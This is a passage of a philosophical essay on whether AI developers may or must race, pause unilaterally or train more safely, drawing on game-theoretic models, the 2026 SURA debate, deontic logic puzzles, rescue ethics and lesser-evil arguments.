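| | W = 1, σ = 0.1 | W = 1, σ = 0.2 | W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
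| Pause even if the rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 | 5.9 |

In the first column, two states that thought catastrophe was five times as bad as winning was good would be in the Trust outcome, where each would stop if it believed the other would. If they thought it was ten times as bad, both would stop without any assurance about the other. Extinction would surely be worse than that for anyone who cares about their country's survival, so on these assumptions it's odd that any government would race. Those that do presumably think the risk is far below 15%, or don't think about it in these terms at all.

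The Subversion outcome matters most for the argument from someone worse, because there the rival would go ahead anyway. Suppose one state's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both act alike (in the notation of Roussel and colleagues, a capability gap of 0.2 with σ at 0.1), and both think catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good. With W at 1, the formulas imply that the leader should pause and the follower should race. Racing alone raises the follower's chance of winning from about 12% to 38%. But the leader poses no risk of catastrophe itself when it pauses, so the total risk is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. The leader therefore does better by pausing, even though it knows that its rival won't.

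This looks like the opposite of the result in the small model, where stopping alone raises the risk, but the two results concern different kinds of stopping. In the preprint, a state that pauses halts temporarily to make its system safe and can still win, whereas a developer that stops in the small model is out of the race for good. Much of the disagreement about unilateral pauses is over which of these a given pause would resemble, and that depends on how long it lasts and how far ahead the leader is.

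The preprint isn't strong evidence about what real governments will do. It has not been peer-reviewed, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model has two players who choose once, and the race ends when one of them wins. The authors expect that adding more players would make pausing less attractive. Their case that governments increasingly fear a loss of control relies on open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. As contrary evidence, Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's determination to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race.

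The model also treats states as single agents. A company's board can't use it to predict what a competitor will do, since a competitor may care more about its share price than about W. But the model suggests that a rival's decision to race depends on what it fears and what it believes about others.

### When refusing changes nothing

Suppose the board tests the factual premises as well as it can and concludes that the outcome will be the same whether or not it trains the model. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines this situation and separates the claim that someone else would do the same thing from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter.

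Glover illustrates small contributions with a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from every villager. The villagers go just as hungry, yet no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover concluded that we have to count harms too small to notice, since otherwise people could excuse any amount of damage by dividing it up.

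The same applies to a large company's staff. Suppose a project employs 1,000 people and adds one percentage point to the risk that all 8 billion people die. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, or 80,000 per employee if they contribute equally. An engineer on the project would be wrong to find it reassuring that her part was a tiny proportion of the whole.

However, if a bandit stays at home and his cousin takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans, so counting beans doesn't answer the claim about replacement. Glover accepted that this excuse can sometimes succeed, but he thought people used it far too readily because they overlooked side effects. Refusing may make it easier for others to refuse, while someone who accepts may find the next compromise easier, and his colleagues may take his presence as a sign that decent people do this work.

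Glover was unsympathetic to people who would still refuse after allowing for all this. He discussed Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's idea that a simple, courageous person may let the lie come into the world, but not through him. If refusing has no good effect, it can look like excessive concern with one's own virtue. The victims of the keen chemist's weapon would probably not accept the explanation that George could have slowed the research down but didn't want to be part of it.

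### Complicity

The main reply is that taking part in a wrong can be objectionable even when it changes nothing. Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by knowingly contributing to it or joining in it. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz used the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 as an example. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have happened even if any one of them had not flown. He argued that each was accountable for what they did together because each intentionally took part, whatever difference his own aircraft made.

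Derek Parfit gave a simpler case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies. If that excused them, nobody would have wronged him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

If five developers race and one of their systems causes a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that the others would have built it. If that excuse worked, the five would have jointly endangered everyone without any of them doing anything wrong. The objection from complicity avoids this result, and it doesn't depend on s, on who would have come first, or on any other number in the models.

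It's less clear how much weight the objection should have. If it were absolute, it would forbid George to take the job even to sabotage the laboratory, and forbid a safety inspector to work inside a company whose business she condemns. The inspector knowingly contributes to the practice, since her approval helps the company sell its products, but she doesn't share its aim, and the public would be worse off without her. Complicity seems better understood as a reason against acting that can be outweighed, and that gets stronger the more someone shares the aim of a wrong, does the essential work, or profits from it. On all three counts, it weighs heavily against a developer training the next frontier model, even one that regrets the race.

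It helps to consider what the likely victims would want. If the people whom George's laboratory threatens begged him to take the job, it would be hard to defend his refusal as respect for them. AI developers can rarely point to such a request. Roussel and colleagues report a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the poll doesn't show what those people would want a careful company to do if others were going to build it anyway, and because it surveyed only Americans, it leaves out most of the people at risk.

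Williams's objection is harder to apply to a company. Taking the job would set George against convictions he has lived by. A company can have a founding mission, but it can't be alienated from itself as George can. Its employees can be, so a director might reasonably resign from a board even when the board's decision is defensible.

### Stopping unilaterally and raising awareness

In late 2026 several writers who all take the danger of extinction seriously argued publicly about these points. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports a global pause, began the argument with a post called *Against SURA*. He coined SURA to stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies, employees and countries that take the problem of controlling AI seriously must all stop, whether or not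 they expect the race to continue without them, and employees should quit even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.

Alexander had earlier complained of the opposite confusion in his March 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes that America and China both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. In *Against SURA* he still prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His complaint is that if it fails, the world would be left with Plan C, in which developers that worry about safety try to do their best in a race.

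In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so Plan C succeeds in a large share of the futures that go well. Plan C needs companies run and staffed by people who understand the danger. If those people all stop or resign, they give up Plan C's chance of success to improve the odds of Plan A, and Alexander doubts that resigning would even do that. He thinks SURA makes sense only on some combination of four assumptions: that making AI safe is close to hopeless, at least in a race; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help to bring about a pause.

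Three of these four are about facts. Mowshowitz disputes Alexander's treatment of them and says that even if all four were false, SURA might still not be a bad idea. He agrees that the low odds of a global pause are Alexander's best point, but replies that it matters how many people stop. If every cautious person left every company, Plan C would suffer, but one more resignation might help both plans by alerting the public. He isn't sure whether the effect on Plan C would be good or bad, and expects it would be good for reasonable versions of SURA.

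Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, but building something that might kill everyone still seems wrong to him in that way. He thinks stopping is the obvious thing to do and anyone who continues needs "a damn good reason". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who could still meet it. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, goes further and holds that each developer must stop regardless of what the others do. On that view, a rival's plans could affect what else a developer should do, such as lobbying for a treaty, but couldn't make it permissible to train.

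Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes Plan C as four steps: the companies that care about safety widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, put everything into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He thinks this is in practice the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, since both assume that "we are the good guys".

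Buterin borrows his standard from Alexander's earlier essays, which preferred methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, as honest debate is supposed to. Racing, like violence, fails this standard, because a company with bad judgement can build a lead as easily as one with good judgement. Buterin also asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every developer that believed itself the most careful kept racing, probably all developers would.

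A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals needs evidence that they don't also have. Its belief may be true even if a rival wrongly believes the same about itself. But in the small model, two developers can't both be right that they carry a 10% risk and the other carries 20%. If neither has better evidence, each should move its estimate towards the case where both carry 15%, in which any chance that others follow is enough to favour stopping. An assessment by outsiders with full access to both companies would count for much more than either company's opinion of itself. Buterin describes his own confidence as medium.

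### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought that the whole dispute over unilateral pauses had focused on a poor version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that a company could stop training and resume if its pause didn't lead others to pause. The company would stop all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, but keep its staff and move them to safety research and products. Because it would be pausing alone, it could define the pause to suit its own teams and adapt the definition as others joined.

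This changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose that pausing costs the careful developer some of its lead, so that if nobody follows and it resumes, its chance of being first has dropped from 40% to 30%. The risk in that case is 17%, where a permanent stop would leave it at 20%. The overall risk of trying the pause is

5s + 17(1 − s) = 17 − 12s,

which is below 16 when s exceeds one in twelve, or about 8%. The threshold for a permanent stop was 27%. So a board that thinks there is a 15% chance that others would follow should reject a permanent stop and accept a conditional pause.

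Critics could dispute the assumption that a pause does so little harm. In comments on *ai pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers warn that progress may partly catch up once a pause ends, which would leave less time for the most dangerous stage. If the developer resumed in a hurry and its own risk rose from 10% to 15%, the threshold for the conditional pause would be about 19%. A country that pauses early may also use up a lead that it would need later, when it has a more dangerous system and a better idea of how to use the time.

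The comments also claim that a single company's halt isn't credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible actors. Attaching conditions to the halt has mixed effects. A rival that expects the pause to end in three months may wait it out. But it gains less by holding out than it would if the careful developer had left for good, and it can join without fearing that it will be the only one to honour a slowdown. Nobody has enough experience of such pauses to say which effect is larger. The few that AI companies announced in 2026 were short and also had other motives.

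A company also has to be able to apply the condition. Irving disagrees with Alexander's assumption that companies would agree more easily to conditional pauses than to plain ones, because a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. For example, a rival might halve its training, or say that it has stopped while it prepares the next run. A developer that wants its pause to be more than a gesture should therefore announce in advance what would count as a rival following, how long it will wait and who will judge.

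People also disagree about whether AI companies need permission to slow down. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says companies that want to slow down can just do so. In the same article, Amodei argues that a collective slowdown needs at least a waiver from competition law, because the authorities might otherwise treat it as collusion. Both could be right, since a company that pauses alone has made no agreement with its competitors. A unilateral pause would then be easier to start than a mutual one, though rivals that agreed to follow might still need the waiver.

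Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes the equivalent for a country in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues that America should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. America should resume only if the negotiations fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more time than America's lead could provide. Amodei, whom he quotes, calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it's possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop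 if it came to believe otherwise.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe, and Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about what happens when worried employees leave. If someone proved that no rival would ever join a pause, Irving's company would go back to training and Lifland's America would resume development. Alexander wants a global pause, so he would probably not object to a company starting one if every rival were certain to follow within a month.

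PauseAI US would give the same advice in both cases. Asking what the other person would conclude if s were zero, and again if it were one, often shows which kind of disagreement it is. A director who would continue even if every rival were certain to stop when she did isn't relying on the claim that someone worse would do it anyway, and should give her other reasons. Perhaps she wants the cures sooner, or thinks the danger is exaggerated.

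The disagreement about duty is sharpest when s is zero. In the original version of the small model, a developer that continues has a 4% chance of causing the catastrophe itself (a 40% chance of being first times a 10% risk), but it cuts the chance that a rival causes it from 20% to 12%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the net reduction of four percentage points saves 320 million lives in expectation. Anyone who thinks the developer must stop regardless has to accept that many more expected deaths so that the company doesn't cause any of them. Letting it continue means accepting that a private company may run a 4% risk of killing everyone, without asking them, because its competitors are worse.

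## Deciding whether the less bad option is required, permitted or still forbidden

Suppose a company's board concludes that training its next model would be wrong, and the company trains it anyway. Most people would say that the company still ought to protect the model from theft and let outsiders test it. But it's puzzling how anyone can have a duty to do a wrong thing in a particular way. A company could also exploit this duty by arguing that since it must train safely, and training safely is a kind of training, it must train.

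### The gentle murder

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester showed that this argument is hard to block. Suppose Smith is going to murder Jones. He ought not to, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Forrester used these two rules and the fact of the murder to derive a contradiction in standard deontic logic, the usual formal system for reasoning about duties.

The two rules in the table come from Robinson's *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (2010), and the later steps come from *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023). M stands for "Smith murders Jones", G for "Smith murders Jones gently", and O for "it ought to be the case that".

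| Line | In symbols | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Smith ought not to murder Jones | O¬M | A moral rule |
| 2. It ought to be that, if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently | O(M → G) | A moral rule |
| 3. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently | M → OG | Line 2 |
| 4. Smith murders Jones | M | A fact |
| 5. Smith ought to murder Jones gently | OG | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6. If Smith murders Jones gently, he murders Jones | G → M | Logic |
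| 7. Smith ought to murder Jones | OM | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8. Smith ought to murder Jones, and it is not the case that he ought to | OM ∧ ¬OM | Lines 1 and 7 |

Line 3 moves the "ought" inside the conditional, which seems safe when the conditional's second half only adds an adverb to its first. Line 7 relies on the rule that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is obligatory too. For instance, if you ought to post a letter today, you ought to post it. Line 8 relies on the rule that nobody has a duty both to do something and not to do it, so line 1 implies that Smith has no duty to murder Jones.

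Forrester suspected that the rule behind line 7 might have to be given up. He recognised that standard deontic logic would then be in serious trouble, though *Forrester's Paradox* (2010) argues that the puzzle is much less deep than he thought. A company can make the same eight-line argument about AI, replacing the murder with a training run and the gentle murder with a training run under outside supervision. The argument would start with a rule against training and conclude that the company has a duty to train.

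### The best of the remaining options

Standard deontic logic counts something as obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where people do everything they should. Nobody murders anyone in those worlds, so the logic provides no way to rank some murders as worse than others.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, one of the most popular repairs is to treat conditional duties as a separate kind of duty instead of building them out of O and "if". O(B | A) means "B ought to be the case, given A". On a standard reading, it is true if B is true in all of the best options in which A is true.

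Smith can leave Jones alone, murder him gently or murder him brutally. Leaving Jones alone is the best of the three options, so Smith ought not to murder him. If we consider only the two murders, the gentle one is better, so O(G | M) is true. But line 5 no longer follows, because the fact that Smith murders Jones means only that he chose one of the two worse options. The best one was still open to him when he chose.

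This logic still implies O(M | M), which means that Smith ought to murder Jones given that he murders Jones. This is trivial because every remaining option is a murder.

The rule "if you train, let outsiders test the model" ranks training with outside testing above training without it, where not training would be better than either. It doesn't imply that the developer may train the model, let alone that it must. A developer can therefore keep every commitment in its safety policy and still be doing something it ought not to do, and its critics can demand a better policy without accepting the training run.

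### When a conditional duty becomes a plain one

Roderick Chisholm had found a related puzzle in 1963, using four sentences that all seem capable of being true together:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The first two sentences seem to imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two seem to imply that he ought not to. The conditional reading helps here too, but it raises the question of when, if ever, Jones has an unconditional duty not to tell them.

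In the encyclopedia's example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always meet her on Saturday. If you don't help her, you ought to apologise on Saturday. Suppose you will stay at home on Friday. The philosopher Judith DeCew argued that this isn't enough to put you under a plain duty, as of Monday, to apologise. The failure must first be settled, meaning that you can no longer avoid it. Until then, your duty is to keep the promise.

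José Carmo and Andrew Jones set a lower bar in a logic they published in 2002. Deciding to break the promise can be enough to make apologising your actual duty, while keeping the promise remains only an ideal one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, much as Enoch did about Professor Procrastinate, that intending to neglect a duty doesn't cancel it, because you can still change your mind on Thursday.

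A board that votes in June to start training in September can't claim in July that its only remaining duty is to train carefully, because it can still cancel the run before it starts or halt it afterwards. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them, so the company's duty from then on is to warn people, help them defend themselves, and perhaps apologise.

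One person may also be unable to prevent a failure that someone else can still avoid. In July, a regulator who cannot stop the run is in the same position as the professor's assistant, and may already have a plain duty to prepare for it.

### Saving one child, both or neither

Smith has a duty to leave Jones alone. Some developers would say their case is different, because nobody is obliged to build AI and they are offering to do good. The philosopher Joe Horton described a puzzle in 2017 about people who are free to do nothing. Pummer (2019) sets out the puzzle and offers a solution in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*.

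Two children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, save one of them by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible, since losing your arms would be a terrible sacrifice, but saving only one seems wrong, since you could save the other with no further sacrifice. If you dislike one of the children and are not going to save both, you are left with a permissible act and a wrong one, so it seems that you ought to let both children die. That conclusion would discourage you from saving a child, so it surely doesn't belong in a sensible morality.

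Horton's answer depends on what you are willing to do. If you aren't willing to give up your arms to save either child, you may do nothing. If you are willing to give them up to save one child, you ought to save both. If you won't save both, you ought to do the next best thing and save one.

Pummer finds two difficulties with this view. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others goes beyond her duty, because being willing to make it obliged her to. It also implies that someone who was willing to give up her arms, but kept them because she loved them too much, acted wrongly, while someone who never considered giving them up did not.

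Pummer thinks the puzzle comes from a mistaken principle, that if two of your three options are permissible and you won't take one of them, you ought to take the other. He tests it with a more extreme case. By pressing a button you can save a hundred children, but you will fall into a pit of red-hot coals and die in agony. Pressing a second button would kill you in the same way and save the same hundred children, but would also prevent another child from losing a foot. You may walk away, and it is wrong to press the first button when you could press the second. The principle therefore has the absurd implication that if you won't press the second button, you ought to let the hundred children die.

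Pummer replaces the principle with a conditional permission. When you have ruled out the best option, you may take the next best, or any remaining option that was permissible from the start. So you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. If there were three children, you ought to save all three or none, but if you aren't going to save all three, you may save two or none, though not just one. If you are going to save at least one of the original two children, you ought to save both.

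He adds that refusing an option is different from not having it. Suppose you could give up both your arms to save a child's left arm, or to save that arm and also another child's life. If the second option didn't exist, giving up your arms for the child's arm might be permissible. When it does exist, choosing to save only the arm could be so disrespectful to the other child that you ought to do nothing instead. Similarly, a developer that turns down a free safeguard isn't in the same position as one that has no safeguard available.

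### How much of this applies to building AI

Suppose a company is free to stay out of drug research, but could enter it with either of two AI systems that would cost the same and cure the same diseases. One refuses to design nerve agents and the other doesn't. If the company enters, it ought to build the one that refuses, even though it was free to build neither, just as a rescuer who is going to save at least one of two children ought to save both.

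The permission to fall back on second best is harder to apply to AI. Saving one child is better than saving neither, so it would be absurd to discourage it. But an unsafe AI system may leave people worse off than no system at all. A milder example from Pummer fits this case better. You may say something nice or say nothing, but it's wrong to say something nasty, so if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing. By the same reasoning, a company that refuses to build the safe version of a system ought not to build the unsafe one.

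| Case | What the agent refuses to do | What remains | What the agent should do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Jones | Leave Jones alone | A gentle or a brutal murder | Smith must choose the gentle one |
| A remark | Say something nice | Saying something nasty, or nothing | The speaker must say nothing |
| Two children | Save both | Saving one or neither | The rescuer may do either |

Developers usually compare themselves to the rescuer. The comparison is fair only if their second-best version would leave the people it endangers safer than if they built nothing. Otherwise, they are in the position of the speaker. Smith's case applies only to a developer that will build something whatever anyone tells it, and the advice to build more safely doesn't excuse that developer.

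A personal sacrifice can also justify an act without making it required. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Pummer's later book, *The Rules of Rescue*, explains his distinction between requiring reasons, which help make an act required, and permitting reasons, which help make it permissible but not required. The loss of your arms is a permitting reason, because it allows you to stay at home without obliging you to.

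A company's losses might permit it to leave a disease uncured, but it's hard to see how they could permit it to endanger bystanders. If the safe version of a product would cost twice as much as the unsafe one, that is a good reason to stay out of the market but a poor reason to build the unsafe one. So developers shouldn't read "the safer version at equal cost" as permission to build the dangerous version whenever it is cheaper.

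### Whether a lesser evil is compulsory

So far we have assumed that the developer is free to stay out of the race. But it might be obliged to join if training its model would make everyone safer than leaving the race to its rivals.

Philosophers usually discuss this question using the example of a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill a trapped workman. Most philosophers who reject consequentialism, the view that only results matter, think she may divert the trolley but doesn't have to.

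Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that a bystander who can save five people by diverting a trolley towards one workman usually has to do so. People ordinarily have a duty to rescue others unless it would require too great a sacrifice or violate somebody's rights. Pulling the lever requires little sacrifice from the bystander. It infringes the workman's right not to be killed, but doesn't violate that right if saving five people is a sufficient justification. In that case neither exception applies, so she must pull the lever.

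One could answer that the bystander would violate the workman's rights, or that becoming a killer is too great a burden to force on anyone. Kerah Gordon-Solmon and Theron Pummer accept Frowe's argument on both points but still think the bystander is free to choose. (Gordon-Solmon also discusses the question in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023).) Gordon-Solmon and Pummer say Frowe assumes that if neither the reasons for saving the five nor the reason not to kill the workman outweighs the other, the two must balance exactly. An exact balance would be rare, and saving one more person's leg would tip it.

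The reasons for and against killing one person to save five may balance only roughly. Someone torn between careers in corporate law and philosophy will probably still be torn if the law firm offers her slightly more money, though she would take the extra money at once if she were choosing between two otherwise identical law firms. If killing one to save five is more like the choice between careers, the bystander may be free to kill or to refrain, whether killing would save five people or six.

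Their illustrative figures suggest how wide this freedom might be. Suppose the bystander may kill one person as a side effect if this saves at least three, and must do so only if it saves more than five times that minimum. She is then free to choose if she would save between three and fifteen people. The right not to be used as a means is stronger. If pushing the workman into the trolley's path is justified only when it saves at least 100 lives, the same multiple leaves her free to choose when it would save between 100 and 500.

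Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, also argues that the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. Frowe's opponents seem right that an exact balance between such different reasons is implausible. But a rough balance leaves the boundaries unclear, and the families of the five could fairly ask why a reason strong enough to justify killing a man isn't strong enough to require the bystander to act. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer agree with Frowe that she must act if the number of people she can save is large enough.

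In the small model of the AI race, a developer that continues prevents twice as many expected deaths as it causes, because it adds a 4% risk of its own and lowers the risk from its rivals by eight percentage points. By the trolley figures, that ratio is too low for continuing to be permitted, and continuing would be required only if the developer prevented more than fifteen times as many deaths as it caused. The real thresholds could be much lower. Even so, a developer can't establish that it is permitted or required to continue just by showing that it would save lives on balance.

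The comparison is unfair to the developer in one way. The workman is safe until the bystander pulls the lever, whereas everyone in the model is already at risk, and each person's risk falls from 20% to 16%. A closer analogy would have the workman tied up among the five.

Philosophers have studied a similar phenomenon called secondary permissibility. *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?* (Graham 2023) defines it as the presence of another option making an otherwise wrong option permissible. Suppose you may divert a trolley so that it kills one man, but you could instead stop it by pushing the same man into its path, in which case he would lose a leg. Pushing him would normally be wrong, but it is permissible here, where it saves his life. Pummer explains this by the man's consent to losing a leg rather than his life, and Graham disputes that account.

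The developer might argue that people would likewise prefer a 16% risk to a 20% risk. They may, though nobody has asked them. But in the trolley case you were entitled to take the worse option yourself, whereas the developer is comparing its plan with what its rivals would do, which the board itself thinks nobody is entitled to do. The developer's case is therefore weaker than yours, though still stronger than that of a company that endangers people who were safe.

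A requirement to take the lesser evil would also affect a company and its staff differently. In *Help! The Ethics of Rescue*, Frowe argues that the duty to rescue is limited by how far people must use themselves as a means to benefit others, and rejects the usual explanation that we may care more about our own interests. An engineer can say that her working life isn't simply a resource for reducing other people's risks, but it is hard to imagine a company saying this about itself. So even if a developer had a duty to stay in the race, it wouldn't follow that any particular engineer had a duty to work there.

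### Killing rats to replace meat

Impossible Foods' tests on rats raise the question of whether someone who believes in rights can accept a duty to harm. The company was testing heme, the ingredient that makes its burger appear to bleed. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a campaign group, condemned the tests and told vegans to buy instead from a company that "does not, has not, and will not ever test on animals".

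Abbate bases her defence of the tests on Regan's idea of counting equal harms equally, but she also sorts harms by seriousness. The most serious, which she calls basic harms, include dying with a worthwhile future ahead, unrelenting agony, and permanent confinement in barren conditions. Losing a limb is serious but not basic, because a person can still lead a decent life without it, while missing out on a cupcake is trivial.

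She derives two principles from this. The first is that we ought to cause a non-basic harm when this is necessary to prevent a basic one. For example, a company might be able to get its ingredient approved by feeding it to animals for a few days, studying their droppings and finding the animals homes. It should do so if this would spare other animals from factory farms, because a stomach ache is a less serious harm than a lifetime in a cage.

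Abbate's second principle is that we ought to cause a basic harm to one individual when this is necessary to prevent basic harms to two or more. It would apply if researchers had to kill the rats to examine their spleens. Unrestricted, it would also require a surgeon to kill a patient for her organs whenever this would save two others. Abbate therefore offers a narrower version that applies only when those saved are victims of injustice. Farm animals have a claim of justice to our help and the rats have a claim not to be harmed. When these claims conflict, she holds that we should protect the greater number.

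The first principle is persuasive, at least when the difference between the harms is large. The second is much less persuasive, even with the restriction. If a gunman has shot two people who will die without new organs, they are victims of injustice, so the restricted principle would still allow a surgeon to kill a visitor to save them. Most rights theorists would say rights are supposed to prevent exactly that.

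Another difficulty is that if people buy less meat, farms will mostly respond by breeding fewer animals, as Abbate recognises. She assumes that life on a factory farm is worse than no life, so preventing it prevents a serious harm. That may be a good reason to sell the burger, but the animals whose claims are supposed to outweigh those of the existing rats will never exist if the plan succeeds.

Abbate uses "necessary" to mean that people won't give up meat soon without an excellent substitute, and that a ban on factory farming is unlikely. But the company itself says the tests only opened the way to larger restaurants and grocery stores, so the benefit to weigh against the harm to the rats is the effect of those extra sales, which is smaller than the burger's total effect. A developer that says a dangerous test is necessary to get its product approved should likewise count only the good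 that approval would add.

Even if Abbate is right about the company, PETA's advice may have been right for vegans. The burger was made for people who like meat, and it saves animals when they buy it instead of beef. A vegan who switches to a different plant-based burger doesn't send anyone back to beef. The company could have had a duty to run the tests while PETA's supporters had no duty to buy the burger.

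The philosophers Katrien Devolder and Matthias Eggel have defended altering the genes of most research animals so that they suffer less, another reform that people who oppose animal research might find hard to judge. This case is closer to the gentle murder than the Impossible Foods case is, because the reform would reduce the suffering in research itself, whereas the Impossible Foods rats suffered for the sake of other animals. If a laboratory is going to experiment on mice, and mice that feel less pain would serve just as well, it ought to use those.

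An opponent of animal research can accept this and still think the experiment is wrong. Regan would, because the laboratory still uses the mouse as a resource even if the mouse feels less pain. The opponent might add that redesigning an animal to suit an experiment also treats it as equipment. That objection has some force, but it's hard to believe that redesigning the animal is worse than letting it suffer a great deal of pain.

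### One reform, four verdicts

The laboratory could stop experimenting, so it has only a conditional duty to adopt the reform. A funding agency that can't end animal research, but can choose which animals it pays for, may have an unconditional duty to pay for the ones that suffer less. Asking whether the reform is right without saying for whom would hide this difference.

The same is true of a law that requires developers to pass outside tests before they release a powerful model. If a developer ought not to build the model, its duty to submit the model for testing applies only if it builds it anyway. Passing the tests doesn't make building the model permissible, although it may be good evidence about whether releasing it would be dangerous.

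A regulator who would prefer a ban but can't get one ought to make developers run safety tests. She isn't building the AI herself, and requiring the tests protects people and infringes nobody's rights, at least if developers have no right to endanger the public.

An employee who is asked to run the tests may accept if they are likely to protect people, even if she thinks the company shouldn't exist. Whether she must accept depends on how much she would have to sacrifice and how well someone else would do the job. But she must not sign a report that she knows is misleading, because signing it would help expose people to a danger they haven't been told about.

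A campaigner for a ban has the most freedom, because the conditional duty to test applies only to people who build models. She may call the tests inadequate and keep demanding a ban. If the tests would save lives, she has good reason not to obstruct them, unless they would also make a ban less likely. That depends on whether reforms entrench the practices they improve.

### Writing test rules for systems that nobody should build

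Suppose a government believes nobody should yet build AI systems above some level of capability, but its legislature has refused to pass a ban. Officials propose a law requiring developers to let outside experts test such systems before release. Some ministers object that this would mean regulating something they consider indefensible.

Their discomfort is understandable, but a government that writes the rules is more like someone who can't stop Smith and can only make sure that he uses the gentler method. By Frowe's criteria it has to act, since the rules would protect people with little sacrifice and violate nobody's rights. Her critics can agree, because they defend the freedom to refuse only when acting would infringe a strong right, such as that of the workman on the side track.

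The government needs to be honest about whether it could pass a ban. If it could pass one with a difficult vote, it has a duty to hold that vote. It has a duty to write test rules only if it refuses to hold the vote. A civil servant with no say over the vote can treat that refusal as settled and draft the best rules she can.

Now suppose strict rules and weak ones would take the same amount of parliamentary time and goodwill. The government ought to pass the strict ones. If it won't, it isn't permitted to do nothing, unlike the children's rescuer, because it would make no sacrifice comparable to hers. Pummer holds that a rescuer who could save both children without any sacrifice ought to save both, and that if she won't, she ought to save one. Likewise, if the government won't pass the strict rules, it should pass the weak ones, assuming they are better than none.

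A law against releasing any system that fails the tests leaves open whether anyone should have built the ones that pass. If the law instead certifies systems as approved, companies will advertise the certificate as permission to build them, even though a duty to test systems doesn't imply that permission. The law could require companies to say that passing the tests isn't approval.

Rules that require testing can also cause harm. Abbate thinks Impossible Foods ought to campaign against the requirements that led it to test on rats. Some AI tests involve removing a model's safeguards to find out what a thief could do with it, which produces a dangerous version that might not otherwise exist. A government that requires such a test shares responsibility if that version gets out. It should accept evidence gathered more safely when that evidence would be equally informative. Otherwise, it should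 specify where and how developers may run the test.

### The conditions for each verdict

The table is for a decision-maker who has already looked for better options and found none. Each agent should go through it separately and stop at the first row that applies.

| Conditions | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The option treats someone as a mere resource | Forbidden, whatever it would achieve | Secretly giving children a manipulative chatbot to see how dependent they become |
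| The option infringes people's rights and prevents too little harm to justify this | Forbidden, though an agent who does it anyway must choose the least harmful version | A developer training a model that would make nobody safer |
| The agent can't stop a practice but can make it less harmful, at modest cost and without infringing rights | Required | A government writing test rules after its legislature has refused a ban |
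| The option infringes rights, but the harm it prevents clearly outweighs this, and acting would not cost the agent too much | Required | Shutting down a power grid to prevent extinction, although some hospital patients will die |
| The option infringes rights, and the reasons for and against it roughly balance | Permitted; the agent may also stay out | Diverting the trolley to save five people, according to Frowe's critics |
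| The option would help people, but at a great cost to the agent | Permitted; the agent may also stay out | An engineer giving up her career to test models at a company she dislikes |
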